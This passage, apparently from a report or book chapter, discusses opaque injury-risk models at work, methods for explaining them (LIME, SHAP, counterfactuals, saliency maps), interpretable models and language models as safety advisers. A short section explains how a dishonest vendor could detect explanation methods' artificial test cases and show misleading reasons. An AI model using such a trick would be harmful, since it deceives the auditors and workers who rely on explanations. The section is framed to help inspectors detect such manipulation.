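Scale is the hardest of the three to deal with, because a computation can be too large for even an expert with full access to follow. But vendors can also use scale as an excuse not to disclose more. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how far scale prevents useful disclosure, since a developer can still reveal a system's objective and training data. This would reveal a lot about a safety model. For example, a buyer who learned that a model predicts *reported*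 injuries could ask how reporting differs between sites without seeing the model's weights.

Steimers and Schneider make a similar distinction between transparency and explainability. Transparency is how much appropriate information reaches the people who need it. Explainability is whether the system can express the main factors behind a result in a form people understand. A developer could publish everything about a large network and still be unable to explain its output, and too much information can also confuse people.

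### What four people can see of one score

Suppose a vendor sells software that estimates each worker's chance of being injured on a given task over the next year, and a company removes workers from the task if their estimate is above 4%. A press operator's estimate is 4.7%. The example is invented, but it is realistic about who knows what.

| Person | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
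| Worker | A notice taking her off the press | Her score, the threshold and the inputs |
| Safety manager | Her score, the threshold and her personnel file | How the software combines the inputs |
| Labour inspector | The company's risk assessment and the vendor's test report | The formula and training data, unless the vendor provides them |
| Developer | The code, every weight and the training data | What the records mean at this plant |

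The developer seems to see everything but can't find the mistake alone in this case. The operator joined the company in January, so her file lists her as new to the task, although she did the same job for six years at another company. The developer can see that the software uses "new to the task" but has no reason to doubt the entry, while the operator knows that she isn't new but doesn't know that the software uses this fact. Somebody has to combine what they know to find the mistake.

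*Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions* (2022) advises developers to ask early on who needs an explanation and what kind would satisfy each of them. Steimers and Schneider suggest that users mainly need to know what the system is for and where its limits are, while auditors and certifiers need all the relevant information. Knowing the system's purpose and limits would be enough for the safety manager on an ordinary day, but not for the operator, who is contesting a decision about herself.

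### From a short rule to a deep network

How much anyone could explain to her also depends on the type of model. The simplest would be a short list of rules, such as "if a worker is new to the task and works more than three nights a week, take her off it; otherwise, leave her on." She could check this in a few seconds. She might still ask why the limit is three nights, and the answer would be in the training data.

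A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The vendor's version might be

z = −6 + 0.9 × (1 if new to the task, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (nights per week) + 0.1 × (overtime hours per week)

chance of injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

According to the file, the operator is new, works four nights a week and does five hours of overtime. Her total is −3.0, which gives the 4.7% chance of injury. If the manager corrects the file, her total falls to −3.9 and her chance of injury to 2.0%, well below the threshold. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) calls such models "glass-box" systems because auditors can inspect the coefficients and see which inputs raise the score. However, the coefficients don't show why an input raises it. New workers may have more accidents, or they may just report more of them, and the 0.9 added for being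 new would be the same either way.

An ensemble combines many small models, often decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number. Suppose the vendor averages 500 trees with up to six questions each. Anyone can follow one tree, but following the operator's whole score could mean answering 3,000 questions, which would take 50 minutes at one second each. The result would be 500 numbers with an average of 4.7%. "New to the task" might appear in 200 of the trees, raising the number in some and lowering it in others, depending on her shift and her machine. None of this is hidden, but it provides no short reason to give her for the score. Steimers and Schneider note that in real applications even decision trees can quickly become too complex to understand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* treats the difference between glass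 boxes and black boxes as a matter of degree.

A deep network passes its inputs through layers of small units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *new* and *night*, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

unit 1 = new + night

unit 2 = new + night − 1, or 0 if that is negative

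risk = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

The risk is 1 for new workers on day shifts and experienced workers on night shifts, and 0 for experienced workers on day shifts and new workers on night shifts. Being new therefore raises the risk on day shifts but lowers it on night shifts, perhaps because new workers on nights always had a mentor. No single weight shows this reversal, although every weight can be inspected.

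A person can try all four combinations of two yes-or-no inputs, but 20 such inputs have more than a million combinations, and a camera picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels. The developer can print out every weight of a camera network, but the effect of each weight depends on many others. Individual inputs don't have useful meanings either, since the brightness of one pixel isn't a reason to stop a press. Zednik adds that networks often learn to represent abstract properties that don't correspond neatly to individual weights. If a network has learned to represent something like "glove", that representation may be spread across thousands of weights.

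*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites Boge's (2022) distinction between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. An engineer can describe every step of the training and still not know what pattern the network learned. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about experts in general.

### Opacity, unpredictability, randomness and error

A system can be opaque without being unpredictable, random or wrong, although people often use "black box" for any system that behaves strangely. If an opaque detector has stopped a press for each of the last 100,000 hands, its behaviour in the same conditions is easy to predict. Conversely, a lottery that chooses workplaces to inspect is easy to understand, but nobody can predict its result.

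Most models aren't random once they are trained. Steimers and Schneider explain that they only seem random because their surroundings are too complex to describe fully. A detector that recognises a worker at noon and misses him at four o'clock has probably received a different picture, perhaps because the sun had moved. Given the same picture, it would normally produce the same score. Steimers and Schneider make an exception for systems that keep learning during use. Large language models are another exception, since they usually choose their words partly at random.

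A model can also be wrong when nothing about it is hidden. The model that compared two sites by their reported injuries used only one number for each, so anyone could understand it completely. It still ranked the more dangerous site as safer, because workers there reported fewer injuries.

### The argument against opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should design models people can understand from the start, because trying to explain black boxes afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. The wider case against using opaque models for such decisions can be set out in four steps:

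1. Some decisions can cost people their health or their livelihood.
2. Nobody should leave such a decision to a system unless people can find its errors, the person affected can contest the result, and somebody can answer for it.
3. If the model is opaque, people can't do these things.
4. Therefore, opaque models should not make such decisions.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which is partly right about finding errors. The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks because they couldn't tell what was wrong with the networks besides the asthma pattern. *Overview of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic and Health Management* (Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2021), a review of systems that monitor industrial equipment, says that a lack of transparency discourages people from troubleshooting and improving a model. But it is too strong to say that people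 can't find errors in an opaque model. An engineer can find out that a detector misses kneeling workers by testing it on pictures of them. Errors that nobody thought to test for are harder to find, and a readable model helps with these if the reader knows enough about the work to notice that something is odd.

The point about contesting decisions is stronger. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* describes a "contestation problem", in which citizens lack the knowledge or the mechanisms to challenge decisions effectively. This matters especially when the decision comes from a public body such as a labour inspectorate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses the view that public decisions must be justified by principles that citizens share. An employer who asks why inspectors keep coming back might reasonably expect more of an explanation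 than the model's good record.

Nor and colleagues say that opacity makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a wrong decision. Howard describes how blame can end up in the wrong place, because some approaches to accident analysis protect the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A company can still accept responsibility for a machine it doesn't understand, as it does when it pays for an injury that nobody can explain, but it can't give the injured person a reason for what happened. Opacity is therefore a serious obstacle to responsibility only if responsibility includes justifying the decision as well as paying for its consequences.

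### Is a good record enough?

Defenders of opaque models reply that a well-tested system deserves trust even if nobody understands it. Medicine has long worked this way. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could prescribe both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. A clear explanation can also be wrong. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from spreading. Trials later showed that less drastic operations gave similar survival.

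Defenders of opaque models add that insisting on readable ones can lead to deaths if the readable models are less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one had 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so the opaque model ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. A gap of this size might not matter when a model is used to list sites to visit, but it could matter a great deal if it meant that a system failed to detect more people in front of a machine.

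*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue that we may be applying a double standard by demanding better explanations from machines than people can give for their own decisions. An experienced inspector who distrusts an employer, for example, may invent her reasons afterwards. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a complete account of every calculation. But an employer can tell the inspector something she didn't know and ask whether it changes her mind, which isn't possible with a score on a screen.

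The main weakness of the reply is that tests cover only the conditions tested, and helmet detectors scored lower on pictures from elsewhere. Aspirin had the same problem. It had been used for more than 80 years before studies in the 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Researchers found the link by comparing sick children with others, so more evidence did eventually solve the problem.

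Understanding how a system works can sometimes replace testing it. An engineer who knows how a light curtain works can calculate that if people walk at 2 metres a second instead of 1.6, the curtain must stand at least 1 metre from the robot arm instead of 0.8. No similar calculation exists for a camera model when the company changes the lighting, so someone has to test the model again. Readable models can also need retesting. The operator's formula is completely clear, but it doesn't show whether being new would add 0.9 at a plant that trains its new workers better.

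### A press that stops and a worker taken off it

The reliability argument works best for a detector that stops a press when somebody reaches in. An explanation at that moment would be useless because the press has to stop before the operator could read it. She can reasonably rely on a detector she doesn't understand if somebody has shown that it almost never misses a hand at her press, with the gloves she wears and the lighting she works in.

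Showing this takes a lot of testing, though. Suppose she reaches in 200 times a day, 250 days a year, which is 50,000 times a year. A detector that misses one reach in 100,000 would miss one about every two years. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than this, the company would need about 300,000 independent test reaches without a single miss, as many reaches as she makes in six years. If the company changes the camera or the gloves, some of that evidence may no longer apply.

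The company should therefore first check whether it needs a trained model. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not grab people. Recognising every possible person is very difficult, but engineers can allow the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can describe completely. The press might need only a light curtain, in which case the company would not have to test 300,000 reaches or work out what a network had learned.

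If the company does use a trained detector, an explanation becomes valuable after a failure, when an engineer has to prevent the next one. Steimers and Schneider suggest that explainability might not be the main concern for a safety function, but that a documented assessment of how far people can interpret the model can help investigators after a failure.

The operator who scores 4.7%, by contrast, has lost a job she wanted, perhaps with overtime pay, and there is plenty of time to give her a reason. A good test record doesn't give her one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that reliability concerns a model's whole track record, which ordinary people can't be expected to assess because that takes statistical expertise. Even if she accepts that the software is right about most workers, she doesn't know whether it is right about her.

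She can find out without understanding the whole model. If the manager shows her the inputs, she can point out that she isn't new, and he can rerun the software with the corrected entry. This works for an ensemble or a deep network as well as for the logistic regression, so at this stage secrecy is a bigger obstacle for her than the model's size.

The model's size becomes a problem if the operator's file is correct and she objects to the rule itself. Suppose the software raises a worker's score for every minor injury she has reported. In a logistic regression, a union representative could see that term at once and warn the manager that people will stop reporting injuries if they could lose their jobs for it. In an ensemble of 500 trees, the same pattern might go unnoticed for years. A vendor whose model uses only a dozen or so inputs should have to show that an opaque model prevents enough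 additional injuries, compared with a simple one, to justify that risk. If the vendor won't even disclose the inputs, the company can't give the operator a fair hearing and shouldn't use the score to take her off the press.

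## Explanations and interpretable models

When a model is too large for a person to follow, its vendor can still offer the press operator a reason for her score by using a second program that examines the model's outputs and produces a short account of them. This account is called a post hoc explanation, and vendors can add one to almost any model without changing it. The alternative is an interpretable model, which a person can follow from start to finish without a second program.

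### Fitting a simple formula around one score

Suppose an opaque model predicts each worker's chance of a reported injury in the next year, using only two facts.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker | 2% | 4% |
| New hire | 3% | 9% |

A new hire on the night shift asks why her score is 9%. In this example she could look at the table, but most models use too many facts for such a table to be readable. Explanation methods are meant to summarise the part relevant to her score.

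LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The program makes altered copies of the case by switching some of its facts off at random, gets the model's score for each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the formula that minimises

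sum over all copies of: weight × (model's score − formula's score)²

while using no more than a handful of facts. Suppose a copy that differs from the new hire in one fact has half the weight of the original, and a copy that differs in both has a quarter. The best formula, in percentage points, is then

risk = 0.2 + 4.7 × (1 if on nights) + 3.7 × (1 if new)

LIME's approximation gives 8.6% for the new hire, close to her real score. It gives only 0.2% for an experienced day worker, whose real score is 2%, but LIME isn't meant to be accurate that far from the case it is explaining.

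For a picture, LIME switches off patches of similar pixels by greying them out. Ribeiro's team point out that this can't explain every model. If a model labels all sepia-toned pictures "retro", no particular patch is responsible. If the model's scores curve sharply even near the case being explained, LIME's linear formula can't describe them faithfully. The researchers suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user the result, which would at least expose the worst explanations.

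### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to a model's inputs. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum equals the average change that input i makes when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

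Take the experienced day worker's 2% as the starting point. Adding "night shift" first raises the score from 2% to 4%, and adding it after "new hire" raises it from 3% to 9%. So the shares are

night shift = ½ × [(4 − 2) + (9 − 3)] = 4 points

new hire = ½ × [(3 − 2) + (9 − 4)] = 3 points

The shares add up to 7 percentage points, the difference between 9% and 2%. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

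The total is exact, but the two shares don't show the effect of combining night work with being new. Night work alone adds 2 points and being new alone adds 1, so the other 4 points come from the combination. SHAP splits those 4 points equally between the two inputs. A manager who sees only "4 and 3" can't tell that most of the increase applies only to new hires on night shifts.

The shares also describe the model, not the factory, so they don't show that ending night work would reduce injuries. The night crew may use the oldest machines, in which case the injuries would continue if the crew used them by day. The shares don't show that the records were right either, because a night supervisor who reports every cut could raise the night-shift score just as real danger would.

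Researchers sometimes draw conclusions that Shapley values can't support. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

In *Automatic generation of insights from workers' actions in industrial workflows*, de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell expert from inexpert workers at a quality-control station. The models scored above 90% on every measure, and the team used automatic explanations of the models' outputs to draw lessons for the inexpert workers. But a habit that identifies experts may not be the reason they are good at the job. Experts might consult the digital assistant less often because they already know the work, and a beginner who copied them would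 probably do worse.

The same mistake with accident data could hurt someone. In the tank-entry example, where permits keep injuries rare, SHAP would show "confined space" lowering the predicted risk. A safety manager who used the SHAP values to prioritize prevention would put the tanks last.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. The press operator scored 4.7%, above the limit of 4%. Under the vendor's formula, she would have stayed on the press if she had worked three hours of overtime a week instead of five (3.9%), if she had worked three night shifts instead of four (3.2%), or if her file had not listed her as new (2.0%).

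All three explanations are correct, but only the last would lead her to the mistake in her file. A vendor that shows only one counterfactual therefore has a lot of influence over what she can contest. The explanation about overtime also sounds like safety advice, but it only shows how to get a lower score.

### Heat maps that survive the loss of the model

For a camera system, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the system's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does a related calculation at a late layer of the network. If the colour falls on a worker's head, a safety manager will probably conclude that the detector has learned to recognise helmets.

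In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and continuing until nothing it had learned was left. Maps from the gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. A third group of maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, although different pixels now counted for and against the answer.

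In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. A helmet has a sharp outline, so such a map would trace it even if the helmet detector had only learned that people outdoors usually wear helmets.

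*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the task and the data. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful for other tasks or data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing doesn't prove a method useful. Researchers still run the test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, treats it as one check among several because of its known shortcomings.

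Another test is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the score falls. However, a picture with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises this problem and warns that a few sample maps can't show whether a method has found anything or just tends to colour certain areas. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so a map that always coloured the centre would often look right. The paper's own results for heat maps were negative, but its task, recognising AI-generated pictures, was unusual. It cites research on ordinary pictures of objects in which several methods beat a random map.

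Helmet pictures are closer to ordinary pictures of objects, which is mildly encouraging. But helmet cameras use object detectors, and most of these tests used classifiers, which label a whole picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to detectors. A buyer could ask a vendor to run the same tests and to compare its saliency maps with one that always colours the centre.

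Explanation methods are easier to judge on data where the right explanation is known. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used data built from logical rules, and every method they analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios. This can happen with a simple "or" rule, such as one that stops a machine if gate A or gate B is open. When both gates are open, closing only one changes nothing, so a method that changes one input at a time would assign no importance to either gate.

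### Different methods, different reasons

The new hire's 9% has several possible explanations, even though the model has only four possible outputs. Suppose 80% of the company's workers are on nights and 10% are new, with the same share of new hires on each shift.

| Method | Night shift | New hire |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with an experienced day worker | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| SHAP, compared with the company's average worker | 0.8 | 4.1 |
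| LIME, with the weights used above | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| LIME, with a tenth of the weight for each difference | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Changing one fact and leaving the other | 6.0 | 5.0 |

All of these figures are calculated correctly. If she is compared with the average worker, night work hardly matters because most of her colleagues also work nights. This reverses the order of the two reasons. SHAP normally makes a similar comparison, because it usually starts from the model's average output. A manager who gets a printout with two bars needs to know which comparison the software made.

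For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods for explaining model predictions in their jobs. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The team then compared six methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed. One of its measures, "feature agreement", is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five inputs that share three score 0.6. Another, "rank agreement", counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position on both lists, so the same lists score 0.2 if only one input is.

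The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples are small, and the people interviewed worked in technology and finance, but a safety manager is probably no better equipped to choose.

When explanation methods disagree about a model, one response is to train the model so that they agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

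Retraining a model can also change the explanation. Suppose the night workers at a factory also do most of the overtime. A model can predict about equally well from either fact, and random choices during training may decide which one it relies on. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. The order of two interchangeable inputs could reverse half the time. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models. This cut reversals to below 1%, and the method treats inputs it can't separate as tied. Telling a worker that the reason is either night work or overtime, and that we can't tell which, would be more honest than naming only one.

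### Explanations made to mislead

A dishonest vendor can exploit LIME and many versions of SHAP because they test the model on artificial cases, which may include impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years' service. The vendor could write software that recognises such cases and scores them on harmless factors, such as shift and experience. The software would score real workers on how many injuries they had reported, but injury reports would not appear in the explanation.

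Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite several demonstrations that explanation providers can manipulate post-hoc methods, and research showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. An inspector who suspected such manipulation would do better to compare the scores of real workers who differ mainly in how many injuries they have reported.

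### Limits that apply to honest explanations

Even an accurate SHAP value may not show how a prediction would change if an input changed. Suppose one model adds 1 percentage point of risk for every weekly hour of overtime, and another subtracts 1 point. Workers average five hours, at which both models predict a 4% risk. A worker who does five hours gets a SHAP value of zero for overtime from both models, because her predicted risk equals the average. But if she worked one hour less, her predicted risk would fall to 3% under the first model and rise to 5% under the second.

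Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method whose shares add up to the difference from a baseline and which treats inputs separately when the model does. This includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is often used for images. If the model can be moderately complex, as most neural networks are, any given share is compatible with models that behave in opposite ways near the case. Knowing only the share therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction of that behavior than guessing.

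The proof shows that such models exist, but ordinary training might rarely produce them. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and checked whether the explanations showed which way a score would move. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it checked single pixels, whereas a person looks at whole regions.

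The researchers propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether an hour less overtime would lower a worker's score, the manager can change her overtime entry from five to four and run the model again. This is simpler than SHAP and can't get the direction of the change in score wrong, but it doesn't show whether the worker would be safer.

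Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be doing, meaning that the models that fit the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the score alone. Without limits on the model, most common explanations are not informative in this sense. For example, a counterfactual may show that the operator's score would be under the limit at three hours of overtime, but an arbitrary model could put it over the limit again at two hours. A guarantee that more overtime never lowers a score would rule this out.

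The paper proves that explanations become informative under certain restrictions, such as limits on how fast a score can change or how deep a decision tree can be. Developers could also provide explanations that hold for a range of similar cases. This is a useful standard for vendors, but an explanation that fails it can still be useful to someone who already knows a lot about the model.

What a program can learn about a model by hiding inputs and observing the score may also be limited. *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that methods such as LIME may be unable to recover a simple explanation even when one exists. Suppose 3 of a model's 20 inputs matter. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information. If each noisy test provides at most half a bit, ten tests provide at most five bits, which is too little for any method to identify the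 set reliably.

These explanations can still help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this fault because the held-out messages contained the same pattern. A developer who sees an odd reason like this can check it by deleting the word and running the program again. An explanation might similarly show that an injury model relied on hours worked after the accident.

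### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using a model that people can follow, instead of adding a second program to explain a black-box model. For tabular data, the main types are rule lists, scoring systems and additive models.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. An inspectorate might use this one to choose its visits: "If the last visit found an unguarded machine, go. Otherwise, if the workplace has saws and nobody has visited for five years, go. Otherwise, don't." A program can fit such a list by scoring many candidates on their share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, where a lower score is better. With a penalty of 0.01, a list with two rules and 20% wrong predictions scores 0.22. If a third rule lowers the errors to 19.5%, the score rises to 0.225, so the program leaves the rule out. The search is difficult because 50 possible conditions give 117,600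 ordered lists of three and over 11 billion of six, so the program needs ways to rule out large groups of lists without trying each one.

A scoring system uses small whole numbers that people can add up by hand. The vendor's formula for the press operator converts easily into one, with 9 points for being new, 4 for each weekly night shift and 1 for each hour of overtime. More than 28 points means a risk above 4%. The operator has 30 points, or 21 if the manager corrects her file.

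Rounding further can change decisions. With 2 points for being new, 1 for each night and 1 for every full four hours of overtime, the limit would be 7 points. The operator would have exactly 7 and stay on the press. Developers can avoid some of these errors by having the computer search for the best whole numbers instead of rounding afterwards.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The fitting program starts with flat curves, adjusts one to reduce the remaining error, moves on to the next, and repeats this many times. People can then look at each curve on a graph. Developers can also add a term for a pair of inputs, so the new hire's score becomes

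2 (starting point) + 2 (night shift) + 1 (new) + 4 (both) = 9%

With this type of model, the manager can see the 4 extra points for new hires on night shifts. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model is another example. SHAP works best on simple models like these. According to Günther and colleagues, it recovers the parts of an additive model that has no pair terms, but people can understand such a model without SHAP.

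### What readability costs

On tabular data, a readable model can be almost as accurate as an opaque one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the readable model's AUC was only 0.017 lower than the opaque one's, and in Johnson and colleagues' estimates, the simple four-year ranking came close to the trained models. The inspectorate has to decide whether having a rule that every employer can understand justifies a few more injuries, and it can't decide that until someone measures the difference in accuracy.

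Nor and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of industrial equipment and found that explainability did not seem to affect performance. But some of those studies used post hoc explanations, which don't change the model and so can't make it less accurate. Also, only one person selected the studies and extracted the data. The review is stronger evidence that the field needs better ways to assess the explanations themselves.

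Images are harder, because a single pixel means little. Developers can build networks that track how much each patch of a picture contributes to the output and show this as a map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes such a classifier, whose maps changed when the researchers randomised its weights. A map doesn't explain why a patch looks like a hand, so it is a much less complete explanation than a rule list. A company considering such a network for a safety function should test it and an ordinary detector on pictures from its own site and compare how many people each one misses.

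A company can also make part of the system interpretable. For example, a neural network could locate people and saws in an image, and a written rule could stop any saw within a metre of a person. Anyone could check the rule and the measured distance, but errors in locating people would be as hard to explain as before.

### A clear model can still be wrong

Reading a model is easier than judging whether its data are sound. Inspecting the model that ranked two sites by their reported injuries would not have revealed the injuries that went unreported. Without doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma, the pneumonia model's rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death might have looked like a discovery.

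A readable model, such as a decision tree, can become too long to follow. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a method that favours short formulas may keep one and drop the other. At a factory where night workers do most of the overtime, the formula might include only night work. After retraining, it might include only overtime and predict equally well. Both formulas would show accurately how the predictions are calculated, but neither would establish what makes the work dangerous.

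Developers also have a reason to look for a readable model, because one of the many equally accurate models may be simple. If they find one, they should show it to people who do the work before anyone relies on it.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. In *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers* (2024), Howard and Schulte called this kind of understanding a highly sought-after goal for the workplace. They cited work that extracted understandable features from a large language model, and hoped it might lead to machines with "an understandable safety profile". They gave no example of a workplace safety system examined in this way.

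One common tool is the probe, a small model trained to detect a concept from the activity of a network's internal units. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An engineer might find that a probe on the press detector can tell gloved hands from bare ones 95% of the time. This shows that the network contains information about gloves, but not that it uses this information to decide whether to stop the press. To test that, the engineer could alter the activity that represents gloves and see whether the network's decisions change.

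*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that methods for explaining an already trained network can succeed but, as people normally use them, don't guarantee a faithful explanation. Standard training rewards a network only for good predictions, so the concepts researchers find in it need not be the ones that determine its output. This criticism supports the paper's own recommendation to build language models to be interpretable from the start, so it may not be impartial, but a network can indeed contain information that it doesn't use.

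Partial knowledge of a network could still make a press safer. If engineers found that the detector relied on skin texture, they would know to test it with gloves before an operator put her hand in. They would still need to run the tests, because finding one thing a network relies on doesn't rule out others.

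## Language models as safety advisers

An injury model can't use facts that its developers left out, but a safety manager can tell a language model that every tank entry needs a permit, or that the night crew uses the oldest machines, and the next answer can take this into account. Its answers can also include questions about missing facts, comments on doubtful data and written reasons. If the complaints about data, context and opacity apply even to language models, they are hard to dismiss for simpler systems.

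### From a prompt to an answer

Given some text, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "Before anyone enters the tank, test the air for", the probabilities might be 0.5 for "oxygen", 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "flammable". In training, the label is the token that came next in a real document, so the model learns what people tend to write. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful.

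A language model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, not the conditions in a tank. Normal air contains 20.9% oxygen, and many documents about confined spaces mention this figure, so "The oxygen level is 20.9%" is a likely sentence whether or not anybody has measured the air.

The influence of training text is easy to see in an older and much smaller model. *RECKONition* (Agnello, Ansaldi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for Italy's accident insurer that learned from accident reports to predict what happened to the worker. Given a worker climbing a ladder, it produced words including "fall", "ankle" and "sprained". Given a woman driving home, it produced "cervical" and "trauma". Every report in its training data described an accident, so it had no examples of drives without one.

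The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts writing, and it affects the probabilities of everything that follows. Many products search a collection of documents and paste the passages they find into the prompt. This lets a model quote a company's permit procedure, but if the search finds last year's version, the answer will probably follow it. If the user adds a picture, another network turns it into numbers that the model processes along with the words. A photo can show a missing guardrail that the user didn't mention, but it can't show the gas in a tank.

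### One physician and 134 workers

Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models as decision support tools*, compared a language model with an occupational physician at an Italian site whose staff build and maintain electrical networks. They used the "Deep Research" mode of Perplexity Pro, a commercial service, but don't name the underlying model, so nobody can repeat the test on the same version or measure how much newer models have improved on it.

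The researchers had the service review the company's risk assessment using 12 set questions. It rated three items as compliant, five as partly compliant and four as non-compliant. The faults it identified included that the document contained no noise or vibration measurements and often relied on protective equipment rather than controls higher in the hierarchy. The data-driven system therefore found faults in its own data, but the questions explicitly covered gaps and neglected risks, so the test doesn't show that the service would have raised them unprompted.

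The service and the physician also listed the hazards of eight jobs, and their lists agreed 93% on average. Every difference was a hazard that the physician listed and the service left out. The service left out heat, cold and other climate exposure for five of the jobs. For drivers and warehouse workers, it left out the risk that vehicles pose to other people. The physician also inspected the building sites, while the service had only documents.

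The gaps in its recommended health checks were more serious. The service left out alcohol tests for electricians and construction workers, who work more than two metres above the ground. It also left out drug tests for drivers and warehouse workers, and tetanus checks for five jobs. For 129 of the 134 workers in the study, its list lacked at least one check that the physician wanted. Vella and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how regulations were interpreted and to knowledge of the site, rather than to the omission of clinically relevant checks. That explanation is generous to the service, since they also write that the physician added the alcohol and tetanus checks to comply with national requirements.

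On fitness for work, the service and the physician agreed about all 134 workers. They judged 96 fit, 27 fit with limitations such as no heavy lifting, and 11 fit with more frequent check-ups. Vella and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 1.00, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

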